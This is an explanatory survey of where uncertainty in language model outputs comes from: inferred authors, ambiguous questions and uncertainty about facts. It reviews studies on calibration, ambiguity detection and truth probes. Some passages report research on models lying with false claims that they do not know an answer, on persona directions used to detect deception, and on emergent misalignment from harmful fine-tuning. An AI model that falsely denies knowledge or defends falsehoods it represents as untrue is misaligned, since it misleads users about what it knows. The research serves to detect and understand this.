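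The 60% for the cat is only the probability of a continuation, since there is no hidden object for it to be a credence about. The 30% for "Sydney" is also the probability of a continuation, but here there is also a fact of the matter, and the model's next-word output doesn't show whether the network represents that fact.

The narrowing also implies that mistakes cluster. Suppose the list of capitals begins with Australia and reaches Turkey later. Once "Sydney" appears, the author must belong to the Sydney group, so the probability of "Istanbul" is 60%. After "Canberra" it is 10%. If the errors did not depend on the author, the probability would be 25% in both cases. Counting answers to one question at a time misses this pattern, which appears only when the same sample answers several questions.

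### Whether models infer a hidden source

The author formula describes what an ideal predictor would do. Several groups have studied whether real networks do something similar, often using hidden sources that are simpler than human writers.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, started from the ability of models to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any further training. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the most probability to "Polish". On their account, each training document has a hidden concept, such as the usual format of a short biography, and the model works out which concept the prompt shares:

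p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts c of p(c | prompt) × p(output | c, prompt)

Each example multiplies the odds between concepts. If every example is twice as likely under the right concept as under a rival, ten examples multiply the odds in favor of the right concept by 1,024.

Such prompts, however, don't look like the training documents. A real biography of Einstein doesn't jump from "German" to Gandhi's name, so every jump between examples is misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's top answer still converges on the best one as examples accumulate, provided that the evidence each example gives for the right concept over every rival outweighs the distortion from the jumps. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution exactly. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per jump.

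They then trained small networks on artificial text with five hidden concepts, about 10 million tokens in all. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length. Learning from the prompt failed in three variations:

- when the training text had only one concept;
- when the transitions between tokens were random;
- when the prompt followed a concept that was absent from training.

Bayes' rule predicts the last failure, since a source that starts with a probability of zero can't gain any. It fits less well with the finding that rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, because a learner who knew the examples were independent would ignore their order. *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (2023) extends the theory to a wider class of text, in which the hidden concept governs other variables that change as the text goes on.

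In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for the inference inside the network. They trained small transformers, the type of network that most language models use, on sequences from random processes with hidden states. An ideal observer of such a process keeps a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state, and updates it after every token.

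One of their examples is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next, because only the fixed pair could have produced those digits. An observer who sees "10" has two possibilities. Either the 1 was fixed and the 0 random, which makes the next digit 0, or the 1 was random and the 0 fixed, which makes it 1. Both observers should give each digit 50%, but their belief states differ. The first is uncertain because the next digit is random, and the second because they don't know which state the process is in.

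Shai and colleagues tested a process with 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next token. They fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the ideal belief states, and compared distances between pairs of states. The true distances between beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's distances, while differences in the next-token predictions accounted for only 31%. The network therefore kept distinctions between beliefs that didn't show in its next prediction. For this process, those distinctions could be recovered only from the activations of all layers combined. The final layer, which only has to predict the next token, had lost some of them.

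For another process, they shuffled the belief states among the inputs to check that the method wasn't finding patterns that weren't there, and the fitted map showed no structure. However, the networks were tiny, and the hidden state was a position in an artificial process, which is far simpler than an author.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, objected that large models break a condition that Bayesian prediction has to meet. The condition applies to data whose order carries no information, such as flips of one coin. If a model has seen n flips and invents the following ones itself, its average prediction must not drift:

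p(flip n+1 is heads | first n flips) = p(flip n+k is heads | first n flips), for every k

This is called the martingale property, and it holds because invented flips contain no new information about the coin. Suppose someone initially considers every bias of the coin equally likely and then sees 7 heads in 10 flips. Their probability of heads on the next flip is 8/12, or 2/3. If they invent that flip by drawing from their own prediction, the probability rises to 9/13 after heads and falls to 8/13 after tails. The average is 2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13, which is again 2/3.

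Falck and colleagues showed models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 50 coin flips and had them continue the sequence. Over 25 more flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent over 100 flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a test with short descriptions of patients.

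The paper notes that an accumulation of small lapses could explain some of this. If a model departs from Bayesian prediction at 1% of steps, it will do so at least once in 22% of runs of 25 flips and in 63% of runs of 100. The experiments therefore limited the length of the runs and excluded outliers, but violations still appeared.

The result refutes the claim that these models predict independent data exactly as a Bayesian would if they knew that the order doesn't matter. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the models infer who is writing. People who make up coin flips tend to avoid long runs of heads, so a model that gives some weight to such an author would drift even if it applied Bayes' rule perfectly. Ordinary prose doesn't satisfy the condition anyway, because the order of sentences matters. The result does show that a good fit over a few tokens doesn't guarantee a good fit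 over many, and that learning from a prompt is at best approximately Bayesian.

More recent studies look for personas directly in larger models. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had two Llama models play deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each role. The direction in which these averages varied most separated the honest roles from the deceptive ones and also helped detect deception in other datasets.

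In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They compared 190 replies that all read "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies, because the model could have answered correctly, and the other 112 were honest. On these identically worded replies, the persona directions separated lies from honest replies no better than random directions did. So a direction that seems to track who is speaking may mostly track how that speaker talks.

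### Mistakes that cancel and mistakes that don't

If a model combines many fallible authors, its best answers can be better than any of theirs, provided their mistakes differ. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some chess position, and the others divide equally among three bad ones. A model of these players gives the best move a probability of 40%. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.5 raises this to 57%, and lowering it to 0.25 raises it to 84%. The probability approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero, so sampling at low temperature works like a vote among the players.

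Zhang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Transcendence*. They trained transformers on records of online chess games between players below a maximum rating. At temperatures near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 played better than anyone in their training data, reaching ratings of around 1,500. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not exceed that rating. They attribute this to the stronger players' games being less varied, which leaves fewer mistakes for the vote to cancel.

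Sampling at a low temperature works like a majority vote, so it can't remove a mistake that most authors share. If 60% of authors repeat a misconception and 40% know better, a model of those authors would give the misconception a probability near 100% at temperatures near zero.

TruthfulQA is a set of questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. As Andreas reports, Lin and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models did worse on it than smaller ones with an ordinary question-and-answer prompt. This makes sense if models that are better at predicting internet text are also better at predicting its misconceptions. The researchers then changed the apparent author without adding any facts about the test questions. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from roughly 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy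 theories lowered it to below 20%.

The same network could produce the true answers, so at least some of the false ones came from its estimate of the author. The remaining 42% are harder to interpret. The model may not have known those answers, careful people may share those misconceptions, or one sentence about a professor may be weak evidence of accuracy.

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi et al., 2023) offers a hypothesis for why a prompt about unrelated questions has any effect. According to Mahadik and Skapars' summary, it proposes that models group truthful and untruthful personas from the training text, and that these groups carry over between topics. This requires that authors who are right about one thing also tend to be right about others. Suppose half of all authors are right on 90% of topics and the other half on 50%, so that a random answer is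 right 70% of the time. After three correct answers, there is an 85% probability that the author belongs to the more reliable half, and an 84% probability that the next answer is right. If every author were instead right about a random 70% of topics, the probability that the next answer is right would still be 70% after three correct answers.

Joshi and colleagues tested this with artificial arithmetic, in which some agents used the correct meaning of an operation and others used a false one. Models extended truthfulness to new cases when the same agents were truthful across operations, but not when truthfulness on one operation was unrelated to truthfulness on another. In existing language models, they could also predict from the activations whether an answer would be truthful before the model had written it. We'd expect this if the question and its context already suggest a kind of author.

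### Whether a role-playing model treats its character's claims as true

If a prompt can make a model give false answers, it matters whether the network's representation of the facts changes too. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, using ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five general characters from past eras. For each, they collected 120 false statements the character would have believed, such as that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

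They measured the network's representation with a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations for 800 true and 800 false statements, that scores new statements. They scaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also made the model assert a false statement and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They then asked questions whose answers depend on the statement, to see whether the model would reason from it.

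When given a written description of the character, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as that character in 100% of tests, but the description had little effect on which statements the network represented as true. The researchers also fine-tuned models in three ways. The first used 300 example answers in the character's voice. The second, a more thorough method called Open Character Training, taught the model a written description of the character's worldview and then trained it on self-descriptions. The third, included for comparison, was emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, causes harmful behavior on many other subjects. The emergent misalignment results are for a different set of false statements, and the shift shown is for statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities.

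| Fine-tuning of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift of false statements toward "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After training on example answers, the model spoke fluently as the character but usually withdrew the character's false claims when challenged, often while staying in character. When claims were both true and accepted in the character's time, it defended them in 64.9% of cases. The other methods changed more than how the model spoke. Open Character Training also raised the rate at which the model denied modern truths by 37.5 percentage points.

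The probe does not show that the facts were entirely secure. The score for the characters' false beliefs rose by only 0.05, to 0.43, after training on example answers, so it must have been about 0.38 before. These beliefs are plausible falsehoods, and they already scored well above the average false statement in the original model. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is rather than to its truth. Its scores did have some connection with behavior, as a model defended statements about 27% of the time when they scored one standard deviation above the mean and about 7% of the time when they scored one below.

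Al Zami and colleagues separately tested what a network represents as known, holding the wording constant. They wrote the same denial of knowledge into the model's reply after 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, then took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. This direction distinguished false denials from identically worded honest ones on two of four models, did so narrowly on a third, and failed on the fourth. In some models, then, the activations contain information about whether the model can answer a question, even when its reply contains a denial.

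These results suggest that a network could represent the fact that Canberra is the capital and still give "Sydney" 30%, because it gives that much weight to an author who is mistaken. Another network could give all its weight to a careful author but split its probability 70/30 between the two cities because it has learned too little about Australia. Both networks would have the same token probabilities and the same answer frequencies over repeated samples. If the page turned out to come from an atlas, the first network's probability for "Sydney" would fall to nearly zero, while the second's would stay at 30%.

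The evidence for the first kind of network is still indirect. Sturgeon and colleagues studied post-trained models that played named characters, while the list of capitals involves a base model and an unknown author. The effect of the Professor Smith prompt is closer to that case, but Lin and colleagues measured only answers.

Some false answers come from outdated training data, not from a mistake about who is writing. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and which names France, the 2018 winner, as the current champion. They describe it as playing a knowledgeable person from an earlier time. Changing the prompt's apparent author wouldn't make the model reliably name Argentina, because the training data doesn't include the result.

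## Uncertainty about what the question means

The question "Who won the World Cup in 2019?" has at least three correct answers: the United States in women's football, England in men's cricket and South Africa in men's rugby. Even if a model has learned all three results and the text makes clear who is writing, the model could still split its probability between the countries, because the question leaves open which tournament the person means.

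Each tournament is one reading of the question. With the author and the facts held fixed, the mixture formula reduces to a sum over readings r:

p(answer | question) = sum over r of p(r | question) × p(answer | r, question)

Uncertainty about what the question means is the spread of p(r | question) across possible readings r. Suppose a model assigns 100% to the correct winner once the sport is specified, and assigns 50% to the football reading, 30% to cricket and 20% to rugby. If England won only the cricket, the model's 30% for England estimates how often people who type these words mean cricket.

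### Three things that look like ambiguity

A clear question can have several correct answers, as "How should I organize my desk?" does. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, therefore call a question ambiguous only if two of its valid answers can't both be true under a single reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because "Tbilisi" and "Atlanta" can't both be true of the same Georgia. "Rome" and "Italy" are both true answers to "Where is the Colosseum?", but a program that counts different answers would treat the two questions alike.

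Other clear questions, such as how many people lived in Tbilisi in 1850, have one correct answer that the model doesn't know. The person asking can't help by explaining what they meant.

The third case is sensitivity to paraphrase, where only the wording changes. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?" mean the same thing. If a model gives Canberra 90% after one and 70% after the other, the difference comes from how the model handles wording, which fine-tuning can change. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, put ambiguous, incomplete and paraphrased prompts into one category, "input uncertainty". That makes sense for locating where variation enters a system, but the remedies differ. Asking the user a follow-up question can resolve an ambiguity, but it can't make a model treat two equivalent wordings alike.

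"Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" is hard to classify. A well-known dataset labels it ambiguous because its answers name a peak, a state and a country. Lee and colleagues count it as a clear question with several compatible answers, since all three describe the same place. Both descriptions fit, because the answers are compatible but it is unclear how much detail the person asking wants. A hiker and a quiz contestant, for example, want different levels of detail.

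### Splitting the entropy with clarifications

To measure how much of a model's uncertainty comes from ambiguity, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, make the readings explicit and compare the answers. The method has four steps:

1. A language model writes a set of clarifications, each stating one reading. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification is that "this country" refers to the US.
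2. The answering model answers the question with each clarification attached. Hou and colleagues estimated each distribution from ten samples, grouped by meaning.
3. The resulting distributions are averaged, with each reading weighted by its probability.
4. The entropy of the average is split into two parts.

The split follows an exact rule:

H(average) = [disagreement between readings] + [sum over r of p(r) × H(answers under r)]

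The first part is the mutual information between the reading and the answer. It measures how many bits of uncertainty about the answer would disappear, on average, if the person said which reading they meant. The second part is the uncertainty that would remain.

This table covers a question with two equally likely readings and two possible answers. The first row is a mixed case, and the other two are extremes.

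| Answers under reading 1 | Answers under reading 2 | Total entropy | Within readings | Between readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, each reading gives a 90/10 split, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The average of the two distributions is 50/50, which has an entropy of 1 bit, so the remaining 0.53 bits come from disagreement between the readings. The average is 50/50 in every row, so it is impossible to tell from the average alone which row produced it.

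Hou and colleagues interpret the uncertainty that remains within each reading of a question as ignorance, assuming that ambiguity is the only other source of uncertainty. This assumption fails for a coin toss. It also fails for the question about the desk, where many good answers to one reading would look like a lack of knowledge.

They tested the method on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of search queries that people have labeled as ambiguous or clear. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a random ambiguous question gets a higher value than a random clear one, so 50% is chance. Semantic entropy for the original question scored 54.9%. Disagreement between readings scored 71.7% when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications and 89.8% when the dataset's human annotators wrote them.

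The gap between those last two figures points to the method's main weakness, its reliance on a model to propose the readings. Suppose the three World Cup readings are equally likely and the model knows every result. The disagreement between readings is then 1.58 bits. If the clarifying model omits rugby, the disagreement falls to 1 bit, and if it proposes only football, the disagreement falls to zero and the question appears unambiguous.

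The weights also matter. If the two readings in the table's first row had probabilities of 90% and 10% instead of 50% each, the disagreement between them would fall from 0.53 to 0.21 bits. The right weights depend on what people mean when they ask the question, but the method sets them by how often the clarifying model produces each reading.

An attempt to clarify a question can also fail. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) requires a clarification to have exactly one answer, which must also be a valid answer to the original question. One of its examples is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which could be about the 1967 film or the 2016 one. Asking who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film has only one answer, but that answer isn't valid for the original question, which is about the snake.

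Using paraphrases can make a question seem more or less ambiguous than it is. In a separate experiment on predicting mistakes, Hou and colleagues had the model rephrase questions to generate the set of clarifications. If the rephrasings all mean the same thing, any disagreement between their answers comes from sensitivity to wording, but the formula would count it as ambiguity. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn of the opposite error in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*. A model may settle on one reading of an ambiguous question while rephrasing it, and the answers then agree despite the ambiguity.

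Chen and colleagues instead made small changes to questions by fixed rules, such as replacing "Who" with "Which person", and measured how much the answers varied. They reasoned that a small change in wording can switch the model from one reading of an ambiguous question to another. Across four datasets and three families of models, the two versions of their method had average AUROCs of 61% to 64%, compared with 49% to 59% for direct questions and repeated sampling. On AmbigQA alone, the two versions ranged from 50% to 63%. These modest scores are also hard to interpret, because a model that is sensitive to wording would vary its answers to clear questions too.

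### How common ambiguity is

To build the AmbigQA dataset, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) had people search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that users had typed into Google. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had several answers. In a sample of 100, the most common cause was an unclear reference to an event (39%). For example, the date *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* "came out" could be November 4, 2001, when it premiered in London, or November 16, when it opened in cinemas.

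Few people would notice that ambiguity before looking up the dates, and "2001" would be correct on both readings. The measured rate therefore depends on how much detail an answer needs and how hard the annotators look. In the training set, where only one person worked on each question, 47% had several answers. The rate also depends on the definition of ambiguity. Lee and colleagues used a criterion under which 206 questions from this dataset are clear, although earlier methods had flagged them as ambiguous. "More than half" is a reasonable figure for factual searches checked against an encyclopedia, but not for questions in general.

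A second dataset, AmbiEnt, tests whether models can state the different meanings of an ambiguous sentence. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected its 1,645 examples in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*. Each example, annotated by linguists, contains an ambiguity that affects whether one sentence follows from another. Human judges accepted 32% of GPT-4's statements of the separate meanings, compared with 90% of the dataset's own.

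A model may recognize that a question is ambiguous without mentioning it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 AmbigQA questions. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most of the models identified about 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the questions, they typically answered over 95% of the time, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

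The title's "knowing" overstates the result, though. Most of the models did worse on clear questions than on ambiguous ones because they often labeled clear questions ambiguous. A model that labeled every question ambiguous would score 100% on the ambiguous questions without being able to tell the two kinds apart. The models were also older, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rates may not hold for current systems.

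### Ambiguity signals inside the network

A model's activations might indicate that a question is ambiguous even if its answers rarely mention ambiguity. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers separated ambiguous from clear questions with 91% to 97% accuracy on two datasets. A single neuron carried much of the signal in two of the models, and three neurons did in the third, Llama 3.1 8B.

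The researchers then altered those neurons while the models processed ambiguous questions they had previously answered directly. On AmbigQA, Llama then declined to answer or asked for clarification 52% of the time, and the other two models did so 18% and 13% of the time, so the neurons can influence whether a model answers. But the researchers derived the direction of the change by comparing questions the model had not answered directly with clear questions. The direction may therefore encode a tendency to avoid answering directly more than a recognition that a question has several readings.

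The classifier may have reached its high accuracy just by detecting extra detail or length, because each clear question was an ambiguous one rewritten with details added, such as "the NBA All-Star game" instead of "the All-Star game". Consistent with this, it separated the two groups within the first few layers, where networks mostly process the surface of the text. Zhang and colleagues also found that the selected neurons rarely flagged ordinary trivia questions, but those tend to be detailed too.

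Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) raise this objection in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* and offer a fairer comparison. They predicted which of AmbigQA's original questions people had labeled ambiguous, without using rewrites as the clear examples. The AUROC was between 69% and 73% for five models. Some information about ambiguity therefore seems to be available, but far less than an accuracy of 97% suggests.

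*Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in medical questions. GPT-4o rewrote clear exam questions as vague ones by leaving out details, using broader terms or adding mild contradictions. A linear classifier on the activations of four models distinguished the two versions with an AUROC of 89% to almost 100%, compared with 45% to 62% for semantic entropy. Since GPT-4o wrote every vague question, the classifier may have learned to recognize missing detail or GPT-4o's style rather than ambiguity.

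When the classifier flagged a vague question, the researchers replaced it with the clear original, as if a user had supplied the missing details. Accuracy rose by an average of 9.5 percentage points. This shows that the details help, but it is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because every question in that test was vague, so a program that always asked for details would have received all of them.

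The medical examples also don't quite fit the idea of a reading. "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" is easy to understand, but it leaves out information about the patient. We can treat each possible patient as a reading, since the person asking can supply the facts, or we can treat the patient's condition as an unknown fact about the world. The entropy formula works either way, but the choice changes what "between readings" and "within readings" mean.

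Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, looked for directions in model activations that separate AmbiEnt's ambiguous sentences from clear rewrites. Adding such a direction made models more likely to label a sentence ambiguous, and the effect was slightly stronger for sentences that were ambiguous. Adding the direction could also mislead a model, as when Llama 3.3 70B's response suggested that a question about the birth of the "current Dalai Lama" was slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title, although "current" specifies which one.

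They then fine-tuned the model while discouraging changes to its activations outside these directions. On AmbigQA, a measure of calibration error fell from 0.543 to 0.090. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 0.127, and the same method with random directions lowered it to 0.136, so the ambiguity directions account for only a small part of the improvement. The researchers say they did not separate ambiguity from uncertainty or difficulty.

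### Using ambiguity to predict errors

A wide spread of answers is a warning sign only if the question is clear. "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" could be about anagrams or dyslexia, and a model that divides its probability between them may be right either way. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested whether information about ambiguity helps predict a model's errors, using six measures of uncertainty. They scored each predictor on a scale from 0, where rejecting the most doubtful answers works no better than rejecting answers at random, to 1, where it removes all the wrong answers first.

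For Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, semantic entropy alone scored 0.42. Using separate error predictors for ambiguous and clear questions raised the score to 0.47 when the predictor was chosen using human labels, and to 0.51 when the labels came from a model. With all six measures combined, using separate predictors with model labels raised the score only from 0.56 to 0.57.

Surprisingly, predicted labels helped semantic entropy more than human labels did. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability of ambiguity is more useful than a yes-or-no label. The predicted labels may also reflect how difficult a question is, which would help predict errors whether or not the question is ambiguous. The improvement with human labels is therefore clearer evidence that ambiguity itself matters.

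### Whether a confident model resolved the ambiguity or missed it

If a model answers the World Cup question with "the United States" 97% of the time, that frequency doesn't show how uncertain the model was about which tournament the question meant. The model may have taken the other tournaments into account and still assigned nearly all the probability to football. It may have assigned football only 60% and given the most likely answer anyway, as a system trained to give correct answers would. Or it may not have taken the other tournaments into account at all.

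One check is to ask about each reading explicitly. Tang and colleagues distinguish the answers that a question allows from those that a particular model can supply. A model that has never learned who voiced the snake in the 2016 *Jungle Book* can give only one answer, however ambiguous the question is. To find out which answers a model can supply, they have it list candidates, write a clarification for each, and then answer the clarified questions afresh. They keep the candidates that the model reliably gives again. This removed many invalid candidates, though a model can repeat a mistake consistently.

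If the model can't answer the question under its other readings, its confidence reflects missing knowledge, although it may still realize that a second film exists. If it can, it had the knowledge but may not have used it. Asking the model whether the question is ambiguous doesn't show which is the case, because the request can prompt it to search for other readings.

A better test changes the context without naming a reading. Suppose the question can only be about football or cricket, with weights of 97% and 3%, and it follows remarks that a cricket fan is 50 times as likely to make as a football fan. Bayes' rule raises the weight of cricket to 61%. A model that weighs readings should become much more likely to answer "England", and one that always gives the most likely answer should switch completely to that answer. A model that doesn't take the cricket reading into account would keep answering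 "the United States", even though it answers "England" when asked about cricket directly.

The classifiers described above learned only to separate ambiguous text from clear text, so they can't show whether a network represents a particular meaning, such as cricket. A stronger experiment would find activations that represent cricket, check that they appear when the model processes the ambiguous question, and test whether strengthening them makes the model answer "England".

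Even a model that passes these tests could give the possible meanings the wrong weights. Checking the weights requires data on how many of the people who ask this question in this setting mean football. If 97% do, the model resolved the ambiguity well, but if 60% do, a model that always answers "the United States" will misunderstand two people in five.

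## Uncertainty about the world

Even when a question has one meaning and its author is careful, "a 70% probability that X" can mean three things. Someone who has forgotten a friend's birthday may be 70% sure that it is in March. A bent coin may land heads on 70% of tosses. In some town, 70% of people may say the Earth is round, while the rest say it is flat.

The first figure measures ignorance, because the friend has only one birthday and anyone could find it by checking a passport. The second measures chance. Even someone who has watched the coin land a million times can't predict the next toss with more than 70% accuracy. The third measures the townspeople's opinions, which don't affect the Earth's shape.

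| Meaning of "70%" | What it describes | Effect of complete knowledge | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance (the birthday) | What someone knows | Moves it to 0% or 100% | See how many answers given with 70% confidence are right |
| Chance (the coin) | How often an event happens | Leaves it at 70% | Count many tosses |
| Opinion (the Earth) | What people say | Leaves it at 70% | Ask many people |

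A single probability can combine ignorance and chance. Suppose a coin lands heads either 50% or 90% of the time, and both are equally likely. The probability of heads is then 70%, with an entropy of 0.88 bits. Learning the coin's true odds would still leave 0.73 bits of uncertainty on average, so ignorance of the odds accounts for 0.15 bits. Ten heads in a row would raise the probability of another to 90%, but if the coin were already known to land heads 70% of the time, the probability would stay at 70%.

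Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, separate ignorance from chance by comparing a model's distribution p with the distribution p* of an ideal model that has no ignorance:

−(sum of p*(v) log₂ p(v) over every token v) = H(p*) + KL(p*, p)

The left side is the model's expected loss. The entropy H(p*) is the part that even the ideal model can't avoid, called aleatoric uncertainty. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures ignorance as the extra loss from using p instead of p*. If a model gives heads a 50% probability when the coin lands heads 70% of the time, its expected loss is 1 bit, of which 0.88 bits come from chance and 0.12 from ignorance. If it gives 70% to the correct month of a birthday, its whole loss of 0.51 bits comes from ignorance.

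This formula doesn't separate differences of opinion from chance. An ideal predictor of the townspeople's answers would assign probabilities of 70% and 30% to the two answers. All 0.88 bits of that uncertainty would count as chance under this formula, even though the shape of the Earth is not a matter of chance.

### Why predicting text can produce confidence in facts

A language model's probabilities can carry information about facts when the writer of a text knew something that the model doesn't, even though base training rewards the model for predicting words.

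Suppose a profile of a scientist reaches the words "Her birthday is in". The probability that the text continues with month m is

p(author writes m) = sum over months x of p(x) × p(author writes m | the true month is x)

Here p(x) is the probability of month x given everything the model has learned. If the author knows the month and writes it correctly, the last factor is 1 when x is m and 0 otherwise, so the sum reduces to p(m). The best prediction of the text then exactly matches the model's uncertainty about the fact. A model that gave March 95% when its evidence supported only 70% would have a higher loss over many such profiles.

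The equality fails if authors make mistakes. If a fifth of them write a wrong month, chosen uniformly at random from the other eleven, a 70% credence in March becomes a 57% probability that the text says March. The equality also fails if authors mention some birthdays more readily than others, which is another case of reporting bias.

The same training can therefore produce all three meanings of "70%". When authors know a fact, the model's probability measures the model's own uncertainty about it. When they report a coin flip they saw, it measures the coin's odds, and when they disagree about a fact, it measures how opinion is divided.

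### Calibration over meanings

If this account is right, base models should be calibrated about facts without being trained for calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) develops and tests a theory of when this happens.

A model's semantic confidence on a question is the total probability it gives to its most likely meaning class, a set of answers that share a meaning. The model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions if, for every confidence level c, the most likely class is correct for a share c of the questions answered with that confidence. This condition is weaker than calibration for every class, because it does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among less likely answers.

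The first part of the theory is an exact equivalence. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every continuation in its top class by 0.64, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one, would lower its confidence to 60% and its average loss by 0.033 bits per question. The relative probabilities of different wordings within each class would stay the same, so the whole gain would come from changing the probabilities of the meanings.

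Nakkiran and colleagues consider every rule that adjusts a model's probabilities by an amount that depends only on its confidence. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such rule would lower its loss. The proof holds for any model and any way of grouping answers, and an approximate version links small calibration errors to small possible reductions in loss.

The next step is to assume that if a network could easily learn an adjustment that lowers its loss, base training would already have found it. This is much weaker than assuming that the network has learned the true distribution. Researchers have proved related but weaker claims, but not the full assumption.

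It is less obvious what makes an adjustment easy, because the model writes one token at a time. Suppose it begins its answer with "Canberra" 40% of the time and with "It's" 60% of the time, and half of the "It's" answers go on to name Canberra. Its total confidence in Canberra is then 70%. To lower this to 60% by the rule above, it must cut "Canberra" as an opening from 40% to 34%, and cut the share of "It's" answers that name Canberra from 50% to 39%. The first change depends on how often "It's" answers name Canberra, which the model must account for before it has written anything.

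So the theory requires that the network can predict its own distribution over answers from the question alone, but not which answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the probability of ending in the top class is available at each step, a small addition to the network can make the adjustment.

This leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Fine-tuning with a loss that isn't proper, as in training on rewards, can make a model miscalibrated. Written reasoning can do the same, because a model that needs to reason can't predict its answer before it starts.

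### Over 650 tests of the theory

The experiments covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of four datasets: grade-school math problems (GSM8K), mostly competition-level math problems (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia questions (TriviaQA) and factual questions chosen to be difficult for earlier OpenAI models (SimpleQA).

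Every prompt contained five example questions with answers in the desired style, either a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for math only, written reasoning. The researchers drew 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. They defined confidence as the share of answers in the largest group, so the experiments measured answer frequency rather than token probability.

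| Model and style of answer | Result |
|---|---|
| Base model, word or sentence | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base model, written reasoning | Underconfident on math |
| Post-trained model, word or sentence | Often overconfident |
| Post-trained model, written reasoning | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

The first prediction held well. Even base models with no more than a billion parameters were calibrated, and more accurate base models were not better calibrated than less accurate ones. Answering in a sentence instead of a word made little difference to calibration, which fits the idea that calibration concerns the meaning of an answer. Calibration also held for math problems that a model is unlikely to solve in one step, because a model that can't do the calculation spreads its answers widely.

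The clearest evidence for the second prediction comes from three related versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version further trained on preferences between pairs of answers. The preference-trained version was much worse calibrated than the other two. This fits the theory, because only the preference training replaced the cross-entropy loss with one that isn't proper. The comparison covers only one model family and one method of preference training, though the wider set of post-trained models was also often overconfident.

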